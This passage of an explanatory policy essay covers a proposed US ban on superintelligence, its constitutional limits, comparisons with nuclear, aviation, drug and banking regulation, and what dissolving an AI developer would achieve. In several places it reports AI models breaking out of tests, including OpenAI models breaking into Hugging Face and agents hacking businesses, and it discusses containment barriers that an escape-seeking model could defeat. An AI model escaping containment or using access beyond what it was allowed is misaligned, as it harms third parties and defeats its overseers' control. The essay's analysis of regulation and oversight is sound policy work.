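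The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. A researcher who trained a programming model knowing it might greatly speed up AI research could face prison even if she had hoped it wouldn't. Sanders and Casar defend the 20-year maximum sentence as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic bomb, but it requires the person to have acted knowingly. An AI developer is more likely than a bomb maker to build something prohibited by accident, because developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

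There is still a case for including recklessness, because a developer's chief executive is unlikely to intend a catastrophe and a law that punished only intent would hardly ever apply. Congress could require knowledge for the precursor traits and let recklessness suffice only for superintelligence itself, where the potential harm is greatest.

### Constitutional limits

A company facing prosecution would probably first argue that the law is too vague. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury. "Could lead to" superintelligence sounds at least as vague. But the main problem in *Johnson* was that judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime instead of looking at what the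 defendant did, and the Court said that laws applying a standard of risk to real conduct are usually valid. A prosecutor could show a jury what a particular model did in testing. The law would be much more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if the department first published the tests and the scores that counted as a violation.

Due process also requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes something valuable from a person or a corporation. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's need to act. A company facing dissolution would lose everything, and the evidence about AI risk is technical and easy to misread, so the company could expect a full hearing and an independent judge. Judge Lin found that the government violated due process by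 denying Anthropic a hearing over a much smaller penalty.

In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards if the meat had been good. By the same reasoning, officials could probably halt a dangerous training run at once and hold a hearing soon after. Once the run had stopped, though, the emergency would no longer justify dissolving the company without a hearing first. If dissolution were a criminal sentence, the company could also demand a jury and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

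A weaker objection rests on the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. When Kansas banned alcohol, the brewer Peter Mugler complained that his brewery had lost most of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had stopped a harmful use of property without taking the property for itself. A ban on training superintelligence looks similar. The answer might change if the government kept a company's weights and used them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when the government made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop.

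A company might do better by arguing that dissolution was out of proportion to the offence. In 1998 the Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to declare that he was taking it out of the country. The money was legally his, and the Court found the forfeiture grossly disproportionate under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers corporations. If it does, the argument would be strong for a company that trained a harmless model during the pause and very weak for one that knowingly built a system able to overthrow the government.

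None of these limits prevents Congress from banning superintelligence. They mostly affect how precisely it must write the ban and how much legal process it must provide before dissolving a company.

### Prospects in December 2026

The bill will almost certainly not pass before this Congress ends in January. Cappelletti judged its chances poor in September because Republicans control both chambers and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules. If the sponsors reintroduce it and it passes, Trump could veto it. Another obstacle, Casar acknowledged, is that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, but would impose the domestic pause without waiting for one.

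Ganglani expects the bill, even if it fails, to make milder rules look like a reasonable compromise. Casar has already moved towards a narrower proposal. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" against it was a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support.

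A skinny bill could leave out the new department and perhaps the charters, which Republicans are least likely to accept, but it would still have to define what it bans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill, in which the closest trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Anthropic has told investors that it must automate that research to keep up with its rivals, so a ban with that wording would criminalize the company's business plan.

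## How nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking handle permission

Casar defends his bill partly by saying that no other industry leaves safety to voluntary promises. He is largely right about permission, since companies in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking need a public body's approval before they can operate, and that body can withdraw it. But these companies also supply most of the evidence about their own safety and often help write the standards, so his claim is less accurate about the safety limits.

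| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden without approval | Building or running a reactor | Carrying passengers in a new type of airliner | Selling a new drug | Taking deposits |
| Who must prove safety | The applicant | The manufacturer | The drug company | The founders, and then the bank for as long as it exists |
| Tolerated risk | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Each catastrophic failure: 1 in a billion per flight hour | No fixed number | Losses above capital: about 1 in 1,000 per year at large banks |
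| Who pays for a disaster | Reactor operators, up to about $16 billion | Airlines, manufacturers and insurers | The manufacturer, with a special fund for vaccines | Shareholders, then a fund that banks finance |
| How permission ends | Regulator's order, effective at once | Regulator's order, effective at once | Withdrawal after a hearing, or emergency suspension | Regulator closes the bank or ends its charter |

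### Nuclear power

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. The applicant has to show that its design provides that protection, and the NRC refuses the licence if the applicant provides too little evidence. In January 2022 it refused one to the start-up Oklo because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

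The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the agency set numerical safety goals. In 1986 it set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of accidental death. It also suggested that a large release of radiation should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. In 1990 the commissioners added a benchmark for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down, whether or not radiation escapes. The chance of core damage should be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

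Officials use these numbers as a guide when they write the rules. The commissioners thought the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, so a company gets its licence by meeting engineering rules, such as those for emergency cooling and containment. Nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, when the country already had dozens of reactors.

In 1980 an advisory committee proposed counting deaths in one large accident more heavily than the same number spread across many small ones. It would have raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would have counted as roughly 4,000 deaths. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left this out of its final goals. The numerical limits in those goals cover the risk to each person living near a plant, but not how many people a single accident could kill.

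Since April 2026, reactor companies have also had an optional licensing route that comes close to letting them set their own limits. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants can propose their own measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet. The NRC still has to accept the proposal. OpenAI also writes its own thresholds, but no federal law requires it to get an official's approval for them.

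The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays for an accident. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

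The NRC can shut a reactor without first going to court. On March 31, 1987, it ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. There had been no accident, and the company got no hearing beforehand. The plant stayed shut for two years while the company changed its managers and retrained its staff.

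### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the rules. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* explains the test for an aircraft's systems. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that such a failure is not expected during the whole working life of that type of aircraft, which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is.

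The figure of one in a billion rests partly on a guess. *AMJ 25.1309*, a piece of European guidance, starts from a target of one serious accident from system failures in ten million flight hours. It assumes, "arbitrarily", that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and allows each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA treats the number as an aid to engineering judgment, so a design can meet it and still be refused approval. Industry also helped shape the rules, which the FAA based on recommendations from advisory working groups.

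Airlines, manufacturers and their insurers pay for crashes. On international flights, a treaty requires the airline to pay for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, even if it was not at fault. The airline must also pay for losses above that amount unless it can show that it was not negligent. Insurers can cover these losses because even a terrible crash kills hundreds of people rather than millions.

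Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and that relied on one sensor at a time. The ban on catastrophic single failures did not stop the design because Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would react correctly within seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees, who acted for the agency while the company paid their salaries.

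On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA followed on March 13, after most other countries, and did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020.

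Congress later gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, but allowed the agency to keep delegating work to them. The FAA had said it would need about 10,000 more staff to do all the work itself.

### Medicines

A drug company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the FDA objects. It can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective, normally through controlled trials that it designs and pays for.

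The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for particular patients and sets no maximum acceptable chance of death. It might approve a cancer drug that kills one patient in 100 and refuse a headache pill that kills one in 100,000. Injured patients generally have to sue the manufacturer for compensation. For most routine vaccines, a small tax on each dose finances a fund that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

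The best-known refusal involved thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell it. At the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

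Kelsey's refusal protected most Americans, but Merrell had given the pills to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, and no law required it to get permission. In 1962 Congress ended approval by default and gave the FDA control over human testing.

Withdrawing a drug against the maker's wishes can take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, but in 2019 a large trial found that it did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023 while its maker contested the decision. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend a drug immediately, but this power seems to have been used only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

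### Banking

A company that wants to take deposits needs a charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency that supervises national banks. The founders have to show that they have enough money, competent managers and a workable plan. Examiners then keep checking the bank for as long as it operates.

A bank must also hold enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. One method in the international rules for large banks aims to keep the chance that loan losses will exceed capital to about one in 1,000 each year. Banks that use this method estimate many of the inputs themselves, so here too companies help measure their own risk.

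If a bank fails anyway, its shareholders lose first. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then protects depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, using a fund that banks pay into. Regulators can act quickly. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, and the next day California's regulator closed the bank and put the FDIC in charge. Depositors had access to their money by the following Monday. Supervisors had recorded 31 unresolved problems at the bank but had not forced it to fix them in time.

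### Why TD Bank kept its charter

Regulators can also end a solvent bank's charter because of a crime. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, section 93 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Violation of provisions of chapter*, requires the OCC to notify the bank that it intends to terminate the charter, and to schedule a hearing. The OCC can choose to start the same process after a conviction for certain reporting offences or for failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme.

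Even then, termination is not automatic. The OCC must consider whether senior executives knew of the crime, whether the bank had policies against it, how fully the bank cooperated, what controls it has added since, and whether the local community would lose banking services.

TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, and three criminal networks moved over $670 million through its accounts. In a letter to the department, Warren (2024) quotes a TD employee who asked how one customer's transaction was "not money laundering" and a colleague who replied that it "100% is".

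But the bank did not plead guilty to money laundering itself. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), it admitted one count under section 371 of the criminal code, a general law against conspiring to commit federal crimes. The charter law lists convictions under other sections, so the OCC had no duty to hold a hearing. The bank's parent company pleaded guilty to the reporting and programme offences, but the charter law does not cover parent companies. Prosecutors could have charged the bank under the money laundering statute's own conspiracy offence, and a conviction for that would have required the OCC to begin the process.

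Warren accused the U.S. Department of Justice of "absurd legal gymnastics" to spare the bank a hearing. The department replied that it had consulted the OCC and other regulators, and that prosecutors must consider harm to employees, shareholders and the public. It did not say whether the threat to the charter had influenced its choice of charge.

TD and its parent paid about $3.1 billion to various agencies and accepted an independent monitor for three years. The OCC also capped the assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion and required them to get permission for new branches and products (Fortune, 2024). According to American Banker's *Warren slams DOJ for side-stepping tougher action against TD*, regulators had been able to revoke charters in laundering cases for more than three decades but had never done so. Some observers thought prosecutors avoided the charge needed for revocation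 because they did not want to unsettle the financial system.

### Tolerated risks and the executives' own estimates

Leaders of AI companies have publicly estimated chances of disaster far above what these regulators accept. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Musk has put the risk of AI destroying the world as high as 20%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Google's Sundar Pichai gave no figure but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew.

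The easiest estimate to compare, because it has a time limit, comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic but does not run the company. He puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other leaders reject such estimates or the fear behind them. Altman declined to give a number, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the worries "made up", as Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*.

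Regulators state reactor risks per year and aircraft risks per flight hour, so the figures need a common unit. If a total chance P is spread evenly over T years, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Hubinger's 10% over ten years becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or 1.05% a year (about one in 95). Amodei and Musk gave no period, so the table uses 20 years. Using ten years instead would roughly double their yearly figures, and using 50 would cut them by about 60%.

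| Event | Tolerated or stated chance | Chance per year | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one US reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Core damage at any US reactor | Same | About 1 in 105 | 95 reactors, each exactly at the benchmark |
| Large release from any US reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year | About 1 in 10,500 | 95 reactors, each exactly at the guideline |
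| One type of catastrophic failure on one airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour | About 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 flight hours a year |
| Any catastrophic system failure on one airliner | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | About 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 flight hours a year |
| Human extinction from AI (Hubinger) | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 95 | Even risk over the decade |
| AI destroys the world (Musk) | Up to 20% | Up to 1 in 90 | 20 years |
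| AI goes "really, really badly" (Amodei) | 25% | About 1 in 70 | 20 years |

The nuclear benchmark would allow core damage somewhere in the United States about once a century, which is roughly the rate of human extinction that Hubinger's estimate implies. Comparing the frequencies alone makes AI look much safer than that estimate implies, because core damage is far less harmful than extinction. The core damage at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known deaths.

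One person's yearly chance of dying is a better measure. When the NRC set its goals, an American had about a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. The goal for a reactor's neighbour was 0.1% of that, or one in two million. Someone who spends 50 hours a year on airliners that just meet the overall target has a one in 200,000 chance of dying from a system failure, assuming that every such accident kills everyone aboard. Extinction would kill everyone, so on Hubinger's estimate each person's chance is at least one in 95. That is about 2,100 times the passenger's risk and 21,000 times the nuclear goal. If his estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be about 20 times the nuclear goal.

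These calculations do not show how dangerous AI is. Engineers estimate reactor risk from tests of parts and decades of operation, and can still underestimate it. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, the world has had five core damage accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the American benchmark.

The AI estimates are not based on a comparable record. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The article's estimates range from Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

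The figures also measure different things, because a regulator's standard limits the risk from one reactor or one aircraft, while the executives are forecasting what a whole industry might cause over many years. Nobody knows how to divide Amodei's 25% among companies or training runs, so it can't be used to show that a particular model would fail a safety test. His forecast may also take into account laws and safeguards that do not exist yet.

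Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. An executive who believes frontier AI carries a risk that high can't also claim that it would meet the standards for reactors or airliners. Drugs are a partial exception, because a dying patient may reasonably accept a greater risk, but the patient chooses to take the drug and bears most of the risk.

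### Which rules would work for AI

A regulator could easily withdraw permission for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a regulator would have to decide beforehand whether to allow publication.

The thalidomide case is a reason to require permission earlier, at the testing stage. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a law that covered only releases would not have applied. Kierans and colleagues also warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The FDA's rule for human trials could work for AI. A developer would submit its plan for a dangerous training run or test and could start after a fixed period unless the regulator objected. But approval by default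 is safe only if the regulator has enough staff to read the plans.

AI models change much faster than reactors or aircraft. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and the FDA usually needs most of a year to review a new drug. OpenAI had an update nearly ready within a month of releasing Astra. A full review of every update would stop most of them or become a formality. Aviation has a shorter route for new versions of approved designs, but the 737 MAX was approved that way, as a variant of an aircraft from the 1960s. Banking offers a better approach, in which officials license the company and examine it continuously. Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved problems show that the examiners would also need to force changes.

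The FDA's method of weighing benefits and risks would be hard to apply to a general AI model, because the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and a general model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may help a doctor, a programmer and a criminal. The NRC's approach suits AI better here, since a regulator can limit harmful outcomes, as the NRC does with large releases of radioactive material, without listing every use.

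A numerical limit for AI could not be enforced today. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposal for federal law leaves even "severe risk" undefined. But regulators licensed reactors for years before they could calculate the overall risk. They did so by requiring several barriers between the fuel and the public. Similarly, the FAA can't work out the probabilities for emergency evacuation equipment, so it still requires particular design features.

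An AI version of the single-failure rule would forbid any test in which the failure of one safeguard could let a dangerous model escape. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in might well have violated this rule, because OpenAI relied mainly on isolating the models.

Extra barriers help less against a model that looks for a way out. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. But a model that can find unknown security flaws might defeat both in the same way, which would make the true chance much closer to one in 1,000. The FAA's guidance expressly excludes sabotage from the outside events its safety analysis covers. AI regulators should therefore be slower to copy the one-in-a-billion figure than any other part of aviation regulation.

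Some delegation is probably unavoidable, since the developers employ most of the people who understand the models. But the regulator should decide for itself how serious a failure would be, because Boeing's own assessment determined how strictly the rules applied to its software. Kierans and colleagues recommend keeping detailed records, as aviation does, so that outsiders can trace how a company designed and tested its software. They also describe the danger of relying on paperwork, since formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima concealed what researchers called the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

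Shared insurance would give AI developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety, as it does for reactor operators. Five developers that each pledged $10 billion could cover the damage from a large cyberattack but not from a global catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues see the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability as a way to encourage companies to accept strict safety standards. Such a cap seems unwise for AI because it would add to the protection that limited liability already gives shareholders.

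TD Bank's case suggests that a review of a developer's licence should not depend on which charge a prosecutor picks. The law could require a hearing whenever the regulator finds that a developer lost control of a model and concealed the fact. The limit on TD's growth is also worth copying. A regulator could forbid a developer to train any model with more computing power than its last one until it has repaired its safeguards. Customers could keep using its existing models.

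## What dissolving an AI company would achieve

Regulators capped TD Bank's growth and left it in business. Dissolving an AI developer would go much further, but the model weights, computers and staff would still exist after the company lost its charter. Whether dissolution made anyone safer would depend on what happened to them.

### The order and the receiver

In the earlier example, a developer released three models without the outside tests it had promised. Suppose Delaware's attorney general proves that its managers lied about the tests, and the Court of Chancery revokes its charter.

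The stock market had valued the developer at $300 billion, but its assets would bring much less if sold separately. It has $10 billion in cash, $20 billion worth of computers, and model weights, software and research that would sell for $30 billion. It owes $15 billion to lenders who can claim the computers if it doesn't pay. It owes another $25 billion to other creditors, including suppliers, customers who paid in advance, and businesses that its agents hacked.

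Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the court can appoint a receiver to take over from the managers or put former directors in charge of the winding up, though a judge who had just found that the managers lied would be very unlikely to choose the former directors. If nobody has taken charge, any creditor, stockholder or director can ask for a receiver, and so can "any other person who shows good cause". A company that the developer's agents had hacked might therefore have a say in who takes control.

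The developer would appeal at once and ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime. If the court agreed, the developer could keep training and releasing models for months. It might also have put its model weights in a subsidiary with a separate charter. The subsidiary would survive the parent's dissolution, and the receiver could sell the subsidiary's shares to a new owner. The attorney general would have to sue the subsidiary too.

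### Three years to wind up

A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court allows, so that it can finish its lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts. It may not continue its old business, but according to a court decision reproduced by Justia, it may still do whatever is necessary to conclude its affairs.

Read strictly, this would require the receiver to switch off the developer's chatbot. A judge would probably allow some months of service, because the court can make any order that is "just and equitable" and a sudden shutdown would hurt customers and lower the price of the business. Many people could move to a rival's chatbot in an afternoon. A hospital or software company that had built products on the model would have to retest them with a different one. Rivals might also lack the computers to serve everyone at first, as OpenAI did in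 September, when high demand for Astra forced it to turn away new Pro subscribers. That shortage would ease as the rivals took over the developer's computers.

Meanwhile the receiver would collect claims. Under the usual procedure, creditors get at least 60 days to submit them, and the court sets money aside for claims likely to appear within five years, or up to ten if it chooses. This reserve would be important for an AI developer because the people it has harmed may not know it yet. Two of the companies that Claude models reached during testing had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Claims can also arrive after the winding up is complete. The National Law Review describes a dissolved company, Krafft, that faced asbestos claims when it could no longer act for itself, so the court required a receiver to defend it.

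A receiver pays creditors before stockholders. In the example, the receiver sells everything for $60 billion, pays the creditors the $40 billion they are owed and gives the remaining $20 billion to the stockholders. The stockholders have lost $280 billion compared with the old market value. Rivals gain some of that value by taking over the customers, but much of it disappears, whereas a fine would have gone to the public.

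### Who ends up with the model

A receiver is supposed to get a good price for the creditors and stockholders, which normally means selling to the highest bidder. For frontier weights, that would probably be another frontier developer, or a large technology company that wanted to become one. The buyer would get a model that the old company had promised to test but released untested, and the buyer would not have made that promise itself. The federal government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, and antitrust law might stop a leading rival, but neither rule is designed to keep the weights from a careless American company. A frontier model also loses much of its value within a year, so the receiver would have to sell quickly, with little time to examine the buyer.

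Even if the model were sold to a careful buyer, others might still have copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Cloud companies that sell access to the model may hold copies, and so may the developer's testing partners.

The computers would go to other AI companies, and so would most of the engineers. California, where many of them work, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. In 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff within a weekend. The old managers could also form a new corporation, as the people behind the sugar trust did in New Jersey. They would still know how to train new models, even though they would not own the old weights.

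After an ordinary winding up, fewer companies would own the same models and computers and employ the same engineers. The managers who lied would have lost control, and work on the next model might stop for several months. That would be useful if the developer had been much more reckless than its rivals. If the buyer was no more careful than the old developer, the Zambian farmer would face about the same risk as before.

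### What the order would have to add

Under the Delaware Code, a judge can issue whatever injunctions "justice and equity shall require" during a dissolution. That seems broad enough to keep a dangerous model off the market, though no Delaware judge is known to have ordered a receiver to destroy an asset worth billions of dollars. An order that dealt with the danger would need several parts:

- A freeze on the weights. Nobody could copy or move them from the day of the ruling, and preferably from the day of the lawsuit. The receiver would make a list of every copy, including backups and those held by cloud companies and partners.
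- A decision on each model. Older models that had caused no trouble could go to a new owner and keep serving customers.
- Sealing before destruction. The court would lock up the dangerous weights until the appeals were over, because nobody could restore them if the developer won. They might also be evidence in other lawsuits. But thieves and foreign governments would want them, so the receiver would have to keep paying a good security team.
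- Control of the training methods. A buyer with the developer's code, data and research notes could train a similar model, so destroying the weights alone might achieve only a delay.
- Conditions on buyers and managers. The buyer of any model would have to accept outside testing, and the managers who lied could not run another frontier developer for a period of years.

Destroying the weights would also hurt some of the people the developer had already harmed. If the $30 billion of weights, software and research in the example became worthless, $30 billion of other property would remain. The lenders would take $15 billion of it by claiming the computers. The other creditors, who are owed $25 billion, would share the remaining $15 billion and get 60 cents for each dollar. The businesses that the agents hacked would lose 40% of their compensation, so they might well ask the judge to sell the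 model. A legislature could prevent this conflict by paying victims first or from a separate fund.

None of these measures would work against a developer that had already published its weights.

### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, shows how a court can end a company while keeping its business going under new rules. Purdue pleaded guilty twice to federal charges over its marketing of the drug, including misleading regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors, according to Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity*. It stayed in business after both pleas. Facing thousands of lawsuits, it filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and its final plan took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026).

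Purdue ceased operations that day. The Hartford Business Journal (2026) reported that the settlement was worth $7.4 billion and barred the Sackler family, which had owned Purdue, from the American opioid business. Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the case, puts the payments to individual victims at up to $865 million in *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*.

Purdue's factories and drugs went to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which belongs to a non-profit foundation and does not have to maximise profits. Knoa Pharma (2026) said at its launch that it would keep making opioids for patients who need them but would not promote them. A court injunction governs how it operates, and a former governor of Montana monitors its compliance. The new directors had no previous connection with Purdue, though the interim chief executive had been Purdue's chief legal officer.

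A judge could treat an AI developer's safer models in the same way, with an injunction that followed each model to its new owner. But Purdue's creditors and the states needed more than six years to reach this result, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then. Marketing rules also suit a pill better than a model, because a pill harms people mainly through how others sell and use it, while a model may break out of a test. A non-profit owner would not solve that problem, since OpenAI's own non-profit controlled the business when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

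### Ordering a company to delete its models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models without dissolving them. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did so in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithm derived from data it had improperly collected from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. It alleged that Everalbum had told many customers it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but had then used customers' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the resulting models. The company survived and changed its name to Paravision.

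The reasoning, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, is that a company should not profit from a model built on data it had no right to use. Experts told CyberScoop that the remedy works because it is costly to a company's business model. A fine, by contrast, lets the company keep what it gained by breaking the law.

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) accepts that model deletion can improve deterrence but argues that it has a serious flaw. An early version, *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024), argues that deletion would often be disproportionate to the offence, and gives the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. If a model cost $1 billion to train and a thousandth of its training data was unlawful, deleting the model would destroy much that the company had obtained lawfully.

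That objection is much weaker when the model itself is the danger. A model that can hack hospitals is dangerous even if its developer paid for all the training data. But the FTC's deletion orders concern the misuse of data, so a court would have little precedent for ordering deletion because of what a model can do.

The FTC has also become less willing to use the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. The same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no payment and no deletion. Clarifai deleted three million photos and the models trained on them anyway, although the FTC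 had not accused it of anything (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company itself certified the deletion to the FTC. For a dangerous frontier model, a court would want outsiders to check the deletion, and even they could not prove that no copy remained.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

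Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after years of fraud. Andersen employees had destroyed documents about Enron. After the firm and the Justice Department failed to agree on a plea, prosecutors charged the whole firm with one count of obstruction of justice (Brickey, 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*).

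A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. According to Ainslie's *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, the sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, but the firm had to agree to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. That effectively closed it, and about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts.

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction, holding that the trial judge's instructions had not accurately explained the law to the jury (O'Connell and Patry, in *Andersen v. U.S*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the instructions had let jurors convict with virtually no proof of culpability. By then the clients and staff had gone elsewhere, so winning the appeal did not bring the firm back.

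Andersen collapsed although no court had dissolved it. It could not do its main business without its clients' trust and regulators' permission, and many clients had left before the verdict. An AI developer that needed a federal charter would be similarly vulnerable. If officials suspended its charter for a year because of a mistaken accusation, most of its engineers might leave before the suspension ended.

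One benefit of Andersen's end was that its former clients had to hire new auditors, who found frauds that nobody had noticed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) used this forced change of auditors to estimate that only about a quarter of corporate frauds are normally detected, and a later version raised the figure to a third. A receiver's engineers might similarly find incidents in an AI developer's records that the company had missed or hidden, but a judge could send in outside examiners without closing the company.

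### Whether convictions destroy companies

Corporate defence lawyers concluded from Andersen's collapse that the government should almost never charge a company with a crime. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how they repeated the story for years and helped move prosecutors away from convictions. Prosecutors came to rely on deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays a penalty and promises reforms, and the government later drops the charge if the company keeps its promises.

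Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, identified 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. In an early draft, described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange, without a merger or a change of name. Another 11 had merged on good terms. Only four had failed, and Markoff did not attribute any of those failures to the conviction.

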